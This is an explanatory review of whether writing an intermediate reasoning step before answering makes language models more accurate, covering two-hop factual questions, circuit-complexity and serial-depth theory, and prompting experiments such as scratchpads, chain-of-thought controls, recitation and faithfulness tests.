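# Does stating an intermediate inference before answering make a language model more accurate?

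## What it means to state an inference first, and how the effect is measured

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. It can give a direct answer to a question, with no reasoning text before it, or it can first write out an intermediate inference, called a stated step, from which the answer follows. One or more stated steps make a chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as a series of reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. The paper reports large gains on mathematical word problems, and developers have since trained models to reason in writing without being asked. Neither fact shows whether a single written inference makes an answer more accurate, or for which questions.

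### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. Turner's *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes how the model then processes these lists through a series of layers with the same structure. Each layer has two stages. First, attention gives each position in the text a weighted average of the information at other positions, with high weights for the relevant ones. Then a small network transforms the numbers at each position separately. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32.

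A forward pass is one run through all the network's layers, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, so a ten-token answer takes ten passes.

Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) states that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes. Each written token enters the next pass at the first layer, like any word of the user's question, and every layer can use it, so a written step becomes input for everything the model writes next.

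### A question with two hops

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) introduces the problem with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model can answer "Yoko Ono" directly, or it can first state that the performer is John Lennon and then answer that his spouse is Yoko Ono.

"Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" is a two-hop question because the answer needs two facts, and the first identifies the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) writes each fact as a triple of entity, relation and entity, here (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Imagine is the source entity, Yoko Ono is the target entity, and John Lennon, who isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity. To answer directly, the model has to find the bridge entity and use it without writing it. Combining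 facts inside the network in this way is called latent reasoning.

Once the model has written "John Lennon", the remaining question is close to an ordinary one-fact question about John Lennon's spouse. The benefit depends on that step being right, because a model that writes the wrong performer will probably go on to name the wrong spouse.

Models often fail the direct version even when they can answer both single questions. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in 2023, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the gap between recalling facts and combining them as persistent.

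Two-hop questions suit experiments because the researcher knows the correct intermediate step in advance, and so can test each fact separately and check whether the bridge entity appears in the output. This is rarely possible with mathematical problems, since many routes lead to the same result. However, two-hop questions are narrow. Balesni and colleagues call combining two remembered facts a convenient proxy for multi-step reasoning, and note that in much practical reasoning the relevant facts may already be in the prompt.

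### One sentence or many pages

Chains of thought range from a single sentence to many pages, and the short ones differ from the long ones in more than length. One of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues gave their models asks whether a sentence saying that Joao Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship is plausible. The worked answer states that Moutinho is a soccer player and that the NFC championship is part of American football, then concludes that the sentence is not plausible. Each step links an entity to an attribute, and almost no reasoning remains after that. Another example settles whether a pear would sink in water by stating the density of a pear, about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre.

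To answer how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500, a model can write out intermediate results, which it has to calculate and cannot simply recall. There are 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, so the total is 9 + 180 + 1,203 = 1,392. A chain of reasoning several pages long may also include plans, checks and corrections. If such a chain raises accuracy, that does not show how naming a single entity would have affected it.

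The length of the text before the answer might also affect accuracy, even if the text is meaningless, because each additional token gives the network another position at which to compute. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reports in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* that such filler greatly improved the direct answers of the most capable models. An answer after filler still counts as direct because the model states no intermediate inference before it.

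### Instruction, demonstration, training

The simplest way to make a model state an inference first is to ask for one. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question, and the model generated its reasoning. They then fed the question and the reasoning back to the model with a second cue, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final answer. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompts contain no worked examples.

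Few-shot prompting puts worked examples, called demonstrations, before the question. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand for arithmetic. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. A plain demonstration gives the question and then the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version puts the working between them, stating that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11.

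Examples and steps can therefore vary independently, and Kojima and colleagues compare all four combinations: a bare question, a question with the instruction to reason, plain examples, and examples with steps. An experiment that compares only examples with steps to a bare question changes two things at once, so some of the gain may come from the examples, which also show the model what sort of answer the task calls for.

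The remaining method is to train the model to write steps. Before 2022, several groups trained new models on written explanations or fine-tuned existing ones, which means continuing their training on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Wei and colleagues observe that good explanations are costly to produce in bulk. Developers of reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering without being asked to, mostly use reinforcement learning instead. Korbak and colleagues describe this training as rewarding the final answer without directly supervising the chain of thought.

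A single experiment can also combine the three routes. When Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts, they included two-hop questions with worked answers in the training data, instructed the models to answer step by step, and put 20 examples in the prompt. High accuracy under those conditions shows that stating the step works, but not which of the three routes the models needed.

### What a fair comparison needs

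In the basic design, the same model answers the same questions twice, once directly and once after stating an intermediate step. For their test on real-world facts, Balesni and colleagues drew 1,500 questions at random for each model from a set of 71,569. They instructed the model to answer once with a single noun phrase and no reasoning, and once step by step.

Small details of the set-up can create or erase a gain. Kojima and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model from OpenAI on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require an unstated intermediate inference, and used two different cues to extract the answers. With a cue fitted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% when it answered directly and 54.8% when it reasoned first. With the plain cue "The answer is", it scored 54.3% directly and 52.3% after reasoning. Changing the cue therefore turned a 42-point gain into a 2-point loss.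 Guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the 12.7% score was probably due to the form of the replies and not to the model's inferences.

A fair comparison also requires checking that the model knows each single fact. If it has never learned who performed Imagine, it will usually fail in both conditions, and we learn nothing about its reasoning from that failure. Balesni and colleagues asked each model the two single questions separately and kept only the two-hop questions for which it got both right. Greenblatt instead checked accuracy across the whole set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt treats 96.8% as the ceiling for direct answers.

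Accuracy also has to be compared with the score from guessing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses a miniature two-hop task that states three birth years, links other people to them by saying who was born in the same year as whom, and asks for a birth year. Guessing one of the three years is right 33.3% of the time. With only two people it would be right 50% of the time, which is why the test uses three. No model in the study reliably beat the one-in-three baseline, so reporting "33% accuracy" without that baseline would have suggested an ability the models didn't have. Greenblatt instead built questions with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one scores under 5%.

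A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut, without making the two hops. It may have memorised the whole answer, or it may produce "Yoko Ono" because that name turns up near "Imagine". Balesni and colleagues removed either the source entity or the first relation from each question, and discarded the question if the model still answered correctly. For example, "Who is the spouse of Imagine?" makes no sense, so a model that answers "Yoko Ono" probably did not identify the performer first. The filter catches some shortcuts but cannot rule out memorised answers.

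Last, the "direct" condition must contain no reasoning. Models do not always obey an instruction to answer at once, and if an answer mentions John Lennon even in passing, the model has stated the intermediate step. In their experiments with invented facts, Balesni and colleagues checked correct direct answers for mentions of the bridge entity. They left reasoning models out of their test on real-world facts because they could not always suppress the chain of thought. Greenblatt included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users cannot switch off, and tried to prevent reasoning by beginning the model's reply for it, capping the length at 20 tokens and counting any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned out of sight. Greenblatt puts the chance that this, or something similar, seriously inflated the results at a bit under 10%.

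### Scoring only where both facts are known

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 two-hop questions and also asks it for each underlying fact separately.

| Single facts the model gets right | Questions | Correct, direct answer | Correct, stated step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 60 | 24 | 54 |
| Only the first | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the second | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 100 | 30 | 58 |

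Over all 100 questions, stating the step raises accuracy from 30% to 58%, a gain of 28 points. But 40 of those questions require a fact that the model lacks, and the few correct answers among them come from guesses or shortcuts. The first row covers the other 60 questions, for which the model has both facts. Accuracy there rises from 40% (24 correct) to 90% (54 correct), a gain of 50 points. The compositionality gap is the share of these 60 questions that the model gets wrong, which is 60% with direct answers and 10% with a stated step.

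The direct condition's 40% should also be compared with the score from guessing. If every question had three equally likely answers, guessing would score 33%, only about seven points lower.

This way of scoring can distort comparisons between models. A model that knows more facts is tested on more questions, and the additional ones may well concern more obscure people and places. Its direct accuracy could then fall below that of a weaker model even though it combines facts just as well. Comparisons between the two conditions within one model avoid this problem because both use the same 60 questions.

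A table like this can show whether stating a step helps one model on one kind of question. Finding out where it helps requires many such comparisons, across tasks that involve calculation, recall or neither. It is harder to find out why it helps, because writing "John Lennon" provides several things at once: a correct intermediate result, a new input to the lowest layer, and a few more tokens over which to compute. Experiments have to vary these separately, for example by using filler tokens. To test whether the model must be shown the pattern, experiments also have to compare a bare instruction with demonstrations of the step, either in the prompt or in the training data.

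## Theory: what a written step can supply that one forward pass cannot

After a model writes "John Lennon", it makes another pass through its layers with that name as an input. Writing the name also splits one question, whose answer may never appear in the training texts, into two whose answers probably do. Either change could raise accuracy. Complexity theory deals with the extra pass, and a statistical argument deals with the gaps in the training texts.

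### Layers limit the number of sequential operations

A transformer performs many operations in parallel within each layer, but an operation that needs one layer's result must wait for a later layer. Because developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, one forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input adds operations to each layer but does not increase the number that can run in sequence.

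Written tokens lift this limit, because a chain of 100 tokens gives the model 100 passes in sequence. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say this increases the model's "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the chain. Filler tokens carry no results forward, so on this account they add only parallel computation.

He and colleagues measured the limit in small transformers that they trained from scratch. Each element of the input changed a running result, and they recorded how many elements a network could process in a single pass and still compute that result. Two-layer networks managed about 8 elements, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Four-layer networks that wrote down the running result after every element were right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written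 results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

### TC0: problems that a fixed number of rounds can solve

To prove what a forward pass can and cannot do, theorists treat it as a circuit, a network of very simple gates. The relevant class of problems is TC0. Its circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 and so allow the circuit to count. A gate can read any number of inputs at once. As the input length n grows, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the longest path from input to output can't get any longer. TC0 thus contains the problems that these circuits can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input.

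Adding a list of numbers modulo 7 is such a problem. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the circuit can count how often each one occurs and combine the counts.

Now suppose that five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and that each instruction in a long list rearranges all five. The task is to find where the ball ends up. The order of the instructions matters here, and most complexity theorists believe that no fixed-depth circuit can solve the problem for lists of every length. The problem is hard because tracking rearrangements of five objects is as difficult as any problem in NC1, a class whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which is the standard assumption, the problem lies outside TC0. Dependence on order is not enough to make a problem this hard, since fixed-depth circuits can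 solve some other order-dependent tasks.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on both tasks. On the rearrangements, networks that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions, and only networks that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the task well. To test whether the extra information in training could explain this difference, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to write them down and read them back. These networks did not solve the rearrangements. The extra training did let shallow networks add modulo 7 on lists of moderate length, but written steps still worked better, especially on long lists.

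### How long the chain has to be

Feng and colleagues studied how transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. They assume that TC0 and NC1 differ and that the network stores each number with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows as a fixed power of the input length, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can answer every problem directly. A transformer that writes out its working needs only five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations, and its width can stay fixed. They also trained small networks on these tasks and two others. With written working, three layers were enough for nearly perfect accuracy, whereas direct answers were mostly below 60% accurate.

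Li and colleagues give a more general construction, in which a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit of T gates. Each token records the output of one gate, which later passes can look up and use as input to other gates. A written value re-enters the network at the first layer, so further computation on it can use all the layers again.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps. They build on their earlier proof that direct answers stay within TC0. The table gives their results and illustrates the number of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens.

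| Growth in written steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most slightly more |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Any task for a machine that reads the input once and has a fixed number of internal states, such as following the cups |
| Polynomial, for example quadratic | about 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

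The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how numbers are rescaled between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with, and they think a polynomial number would probably require too much computation on a large model.

These results support long working on long problems, but give much less support to stating a single inference. He and colleagues prove that any fixed number of passes still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, so one sentence before the answer does not take a transformer out of TC0. In their experiments, networks that had to process several elements between one written running result and the next did no better than guessing. A second pass does roughly double the depth available to a particular network. That could matter for a question just beyond what one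 pass can compute, but the theorems don't identify such questions.

### Opaque serial depth

A complexity class such as TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it does not distinguish a model with 20 layers from one with 100. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring each model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. An ordinary transformer's readable steps are its tokens, so its opaque serial depth is essentially the depth of one forward pass.

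Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by breaking the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs each. Counting layers would be too crude, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Under their measure, adding four numbers takes two levels, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9: 2 for the first hidden layer, 4 for the second and 3 for the output.

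The same method gives upper bounds on depth of 4,490 for the smallest of four Gemma 3 models from Google and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length. Text length contributes very little to the depth; doubling it adds 20 for the largest model.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for which steps count as readable. Under this rule, ordinary later training, such as reinforcement learning, doesn't change a model's measured depth. The depth of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, closely follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Redwood Research reports that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A chain of thought doesn't raise the depth, however long it gets, because each token interrupts the unreadable computation. A model that fed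 its internal state back to the first layer in place of text would add the depth of a full pass with every step. Looped models, which repeat their layers before producing a token, also have greater depth.

The units of depth are tiny, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean 11,662 inferences. Adding up 4,096 numbers uses 12 units, and looking up a single remembered fact may take hundreds. The figures are also upper bounds on what the network could do in sequence.

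### Two facts stored in the wrong order

A network can have enough layers for two lookups and still be unable to do them in the right order. Balesni and colleagues start from earlier evidence that a transformer stores a fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. In the Imagine question, suppose the network stores the performer around layer 20 and Lennon's spouse around layer 10. By the time the forward pass has identified Lennon, it is already past the layers that store his wife's name, and it cannot go back.

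Once the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters the next pass at the first layer and is available at layer 10 for looking up the spouse. The order in which the network stores the two facts therefore no longer matters.

By this argument, direct accuracy should be roughly 50% if facts are spread evenly over the layers and order is the only obstacle, because two facts would be in the right order half the time. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because a model may store a fact in more than one place. For example, if each fact had two copies in random layers, the facts would be in the wrong order only when both copies of the second came before both copies of the first. That happens one time in six, so direct accuracy would be about 83%.

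Something else must therefore help explain why a model scores well below 50% on questions for which it knows both facts. The order of the layers that store the facts is at most part of the explanation, since models still failed when answering directly after Balesni and colleagues trained invented facts into the right layers.

### Facts that never appeared together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives a reason for stating a step that is unrelated to layers. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page about a country doesn't usually describe the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages has seen France with Paris and Paris with an oceanic climate, but it has rarely seen the phrase "France's capital" with a climate. If it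 first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two associations it has learned well instead of one it has hardly learned.

In terms of probability, let A be what the question mentions, B the intermediate fact and C the answer. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over all possible values of B. A model can learn both factors on the right from texts that never mention A and C together.

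Prystawski and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, predicting through intermediate variables is more accurate on average than predicting directly. The variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the training data show only neighbouring pairs, and the training objective pulls predictions slightly towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appeared together, nothing in the data counteracts this pull, so the best direct prediction is a uniform guess. The step-by-step prediction is a mixture of the truth and a uniform guess. If the true chance of "yes" is 90% and the truth has 80% of the weight, the step-by-step estimate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, while the direct estimate is 50%. The proof concerns the best possible predictor under this objective, so adding layers would not close the gap.

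They then trained ten-layer transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables and tested them on pairs of variables that never appeared together in the training data. When each training sample covered a small group of closely linked variables, generating intermediate variables first made the predictions much more accurate. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. No one specified which variables the networks should generate, but the ones they generated captured the whole connection between question and answer 70% of the time.

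The gain depended on the training data. When the samples covered nearly all the variables at once, intermediate steps brought no substantial benefit. When the groups did not match the real connections, the networks never learned reliable links from which to build useful intermediate steps. Direct predictions were already almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in the local samples. Likewise, a model whose training text often states that Yoko Ono was married to the singer of "Imagine" may be able to make that connection without mentioning John Lennon.

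This evidence comes from small networks and yes-or-no variables, but it suggests that a stated step should help more on some questions than on others with the same number of hops, depending on which facts the training texts mentioned together. The depth argument does not predict this difference.

### When the stated step is wrong

A written step can also introduce errors. Suppose a model names the right performer for 95% of songs and, when given the right performer, names the right spouse 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, and a wrong performer always leads to a wrong spouse, the model answers 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the two-hop questions correctly after stating the step. The errors may well occur together, since obscure songs often have obscure performers. But however much they overlap, the model must know both facts for between 85% and 90% of the questions, so assuming independence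 makes little difference here.

Whether 85.5% is an improvement depends on the accuracy of the direct answers. If the model gets 40% right directly, stating the step adds 45.5 points. If it has memorised many of the complete answers and gets 92% right directly, stating the step lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, so at least 65 of every 1,000 questions go from right to wrong. For example, the model might be ready to answer "Yoko Ono" from memory but write that the performer is Paul McCartney, and then name one of McCartney's wives.

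A stated step can do harm even without memorised answers, because it commits the model to one value of B, whereas the formula above sums over all of them. Suppose a question asks for the birth country of a building's architect, and the model assigns a 40% probability to an architect born in Spain and 35% and 25% to two born in Italy. The total probability is then 60% for Italy and 40% for Spain, but if the model writes down the most likely architect, it will answer Spain. A direct answer could in principle weigh all three candidates, if the network can do this within one pass. Prystawski and colleagues found a related problem when they averaged predictions over sampled chains. The error was much higher with only a few chains than with the ten they used.

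Errors also accumulate in longer chains. If each step is correct 95% of the time, ten steps are all correct only about 60% of the time, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes.

### What a network could compute and what a trained one does

Most of the theorems about written steps prove only that some setting of a network's parameters would solve a problem, and training may never find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal state this caveat, and Feng and colleagues leave open how a prompt gets a model to write its steps and how well the steps carry over to new problems. The limits on direct answers are stronger because they apply to every parameter setting, and so to every training method. But they guarantee failure only at some sufficiently large problem size, which may be far beyond anything a user would ask.

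Two hops are very few by this standard. If each lookup takes a few layers, Llama 3 8B has enough for both with its 32 layers. The eight-layer networks that He and colleagues trained could follow about 110 dependent steps in a single pass. The depth theorems don't imply that a current model must fail to combine two facts, so when it does fail, the explanation must be where it stores them, which texts it learned them from, or what its training rewarded.

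The same experiments give direct evidence that a model's ability can fall well short of what its depth allows. On one task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve completely, the small networks scored only 25% when they answered long inputs directly, because training did not find the solution. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, an object's starting orientation, four rotations to apply in order, and a full list of what each rotation does. It named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after a full chain of thought, and at most 3% of the time without one. Guessing would be correct just under 2% of the time.

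## Prompting experiments: the size of the gain and what causes it

In theory, writing an intermediate step can help a model, but the theory does not predict how much a trained model gains on an ordinary question. Researchers began to measure the gain in 2021, both on long calculations and on questions that depend on a single fact.

### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, a model first wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. Other models learned addition from only the problems and their answers.

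All of these models were trained to add numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to do this, but those without them failed even at the largest size, 1 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were not in the training data, the models without scratchpads failed completely, while the accuracy of those with scratchpads rose with model size.

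The gains were smaller on other tasks. Given four examples in its prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it first wrote out the value of each term. After fine-tuning on short artificial Python programs, the same model correctly predicted the output of 20% of new programs when it answered directly and 41.5% when it first listed every line the program would run and the variables' values after each line.

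On Python programs written by people, the scratchpad at first did worse than direct answers. After training on 374 programming tasks, the model solved 5.1% of the test tasks with a scratchpad and 10.3% without one. A task counted as solved only if the model got all three of its inputs right. On individual inputs the scratchpad was slightly ahead, at 24.6% against 22.0%. Nye and colleagues then added 17,000 machine-written programs to the training data, and the model solved 17.3% of the tasks with a scratchpad and 5.1% without one. A model may therefore need a lot of training on a long and exact format before the format improves its accuracy.

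A model trained with a scratchpad also sees more information in training, because its examples include the intermediate steps. To test whether this explained the gain on addition problems, Nye and colleagues took such models and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the models had to write out the steps when answering.

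### Worked reasoning in the prompt

Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering without extra training. Both of their conditions included demonstrations, which differed only in whether they contained written reasoning. The table gives results for the largest version of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

| Task | Direct answer (%) | Stated steps (%) | Gain (points) |
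|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 |
| Word problems with several operations (MultiArith) | 42.2 | 94.7 | 52.5 |
| Word problems with one operation (SingleOp) | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 80.5 | 95.4 | 14.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions with an unstated inference (StrategyQA) | 68.6 | 77.8 | 9.2 |
| Everyday common sense (CSQA) | 78.1 | 79.9 | 1.8 |

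The StrategyQA score with steps comes from the paper's full results; its main text gives 75.6%.

The gain was largest on problems with several steps and poor direct answers. An extreme case is joining the last letters of the words in a name. PaLM got 7.6% of two-word names right when it answered directly and nearly all of them when it wrote the steps first. With the same two-word examples in its prompt, it got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right when it wrote the steps, and almost none when it answered directly.

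Results were more mixed on questions that need only one or two inferences. On the sports task, which has questions like the one about Joao Moutinho, the model does something close to stating a fact before answering, and PaLM gained 15 points. But on CSQA, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.5% for the largest GPT-3 model and from 82.3% to 77.9% for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

Small models mostly did not improve on arithmetic, and many got worse. A GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K and from 13.5% to 3.9% on problems with a single operation. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, but some smaller models in their results also improved. PaLM with 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K, and even the 8-billion version gained 20 points on the sports task.

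The researchers found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, were weak at arithmetic, and often gave no identifiable final answer. Missing answers can make reasoning look less effective than it is. For example, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 0.9% on StrategyQA when prompted to reason in steps, far below what guessing would score.

Wei and colleagues also read a sample of the reasoning that LaMDA, another Google model, produced on GSM8K. Of 50 chains that ended in the right answer, all but one or two were sound. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were nearly correct, with flaws such as a calculation slip or one missing step, and the rest contained major errors.

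### Equations, dots and reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of the gain with three controls on LaMDA, in its version with 137 billion parameters.

| What the model writes | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS, simpler word problems (%) | Sports (%) | Last letters (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 |
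| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 |

On GSM8K, writing only the equation before answering brought no gain, so the equation cannot be the only reason the chain of thought helps. The hard part of these problems is finding the equation. In one of them, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When asked for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. When it reasoned in words, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second period, and so 9 in total.

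On the simpler problems, however, the equation produced about half of the gain (6.9 of 14.7 points on MAWPS). On SVAMP, another set of word problems, it produced 5.6 of 7.2 points. A short, exact statement can thus produce much of the gain from a longer explanation when the model can easily derive that statement from the question.

LaMDA did about as well when it wrote filler dots before the answer as when it answered directly, so extra computation did not explain its gains from writing out reasoning. The control is imperfect because the model wrote one dot for each character of the equation, and the reasoning the dots replaced was often longer.

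In the remaining control, the examples in the prompt contained the same worked reasoning, but the model had to answer before writing its own. Accuracy stayed near the baseline on most tasks, which rules out that reading the examples' reasoning is enough to retrieve the relevant knowledge. Writing a relevant fact may still help the model recall more, but this control couldn't test that because the model wrote its reasoning after answering.

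### Writing down a fact first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested this kind of recall more directly. They used five examples to show GPT-3 how to write a fact that bears on a question without answering it. For "Penguins have ___ wings", a suitable fact was that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird, but "Penguins have two wings" was unsuitable because it gives the answer.

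GPT-3 wrote up to 20 statements for each question. A second model, usually Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, answered the question once with each statement added, and its most confident answer became the final one. T5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on numerical facts about everyday things (NumerSense), from 39.9% to 47.3% on CSQA, and from 44.9% to 55.0% on school science (QASC). Models already trained on the task gained less, between 0.2 and 3.6 points.

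The content of the statements mattered. Random sentences from GPT-3 raised T5's score on NumerSense by only 1 point and cut its score on CSQA from 39.9% to 21.8%. But much of the gain may have come from giving T5 access to what a far larger model knew. When GPT-3 answered using its own statements, which is the better test for our question, it still gained 9 points on NumerSense. This gain came from choosing among many statements, so a single one might have helped less.

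False statements sometimes made T5's answers worse. Liu and colleagues had two experts judge statements that had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The experts rated 93% of the statements that corrected an answer as helpful. Of the statements that made a right answer wrong, they rated 39% as harmful and 21% as helpful, so even a statement they considered helpful sometimes misled the model. Of the 39% rated harmful, 86% were false.

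Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had a model recite a whole passage from memory and then use it to answer a question. Their example is the tenth decimal of π. Few texts state that it is 5, but many list the digits, so a model can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the last one. Prystawski and colleagues make a similar argument about facts that never appear together in training.

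Each model recited 20 passages per question, answered from each, and gave the most common answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the score of PaLM with 62 billion parameters rose from 25.8% to 28.7%, and that of Codex from 31.5% to 35.8%. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, PaLM scored 20.5% when answering directly, 23.7% with a chain of thought and 26.5% with recitation.

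The direct answers had no such vote. Sun and colleagues also report how often individual recitations led to a right answer on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. For UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, the figures add up to 45.7%, below the 48.7% it scored when answering directly. Meta's OPT, with 30 billion parameters, scored 42.6% with a single recitation and 45.9% with a direct answer. On this test, the whole gain therefore came from the vote, and a single randomly sampled recitation slightly lowered accuracy. The comparison between recitation and chain of thought on HotpotQA is fairer, since both used 20 attempts.

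UL2 answered correctly about 81% of the time when the passage it recited contained the right answer, and about 21% of the time when the passage didn't. Some of this difference must reflect how hard the questions were, since a model that cannot recite the answer probably doesn't know it. But the quality of the passage also matters by itself. On Natural Questions, UL2 scored 10.2% with no passage, 14.2% with its own recitations and 41.0% when the researchers supplied the correct passage.

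### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

A reasoning step can raise accuracy only if it changes some answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how often written reasoning changes a model's answer. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions, typically in about four sentences, and then altered the reasoning before the model chose an answer.

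In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after the full reasoning. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. For example, one question asked what share of a people own at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. Because 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%, which was also wrong.

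The table gives each test a score from 0 (the change never affected the answer) to 1 (it always did), averaged over the places where the researchers made the change.

| Task | Direct answer (%) | With reasoning (%) | Effect of cutting short | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
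| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

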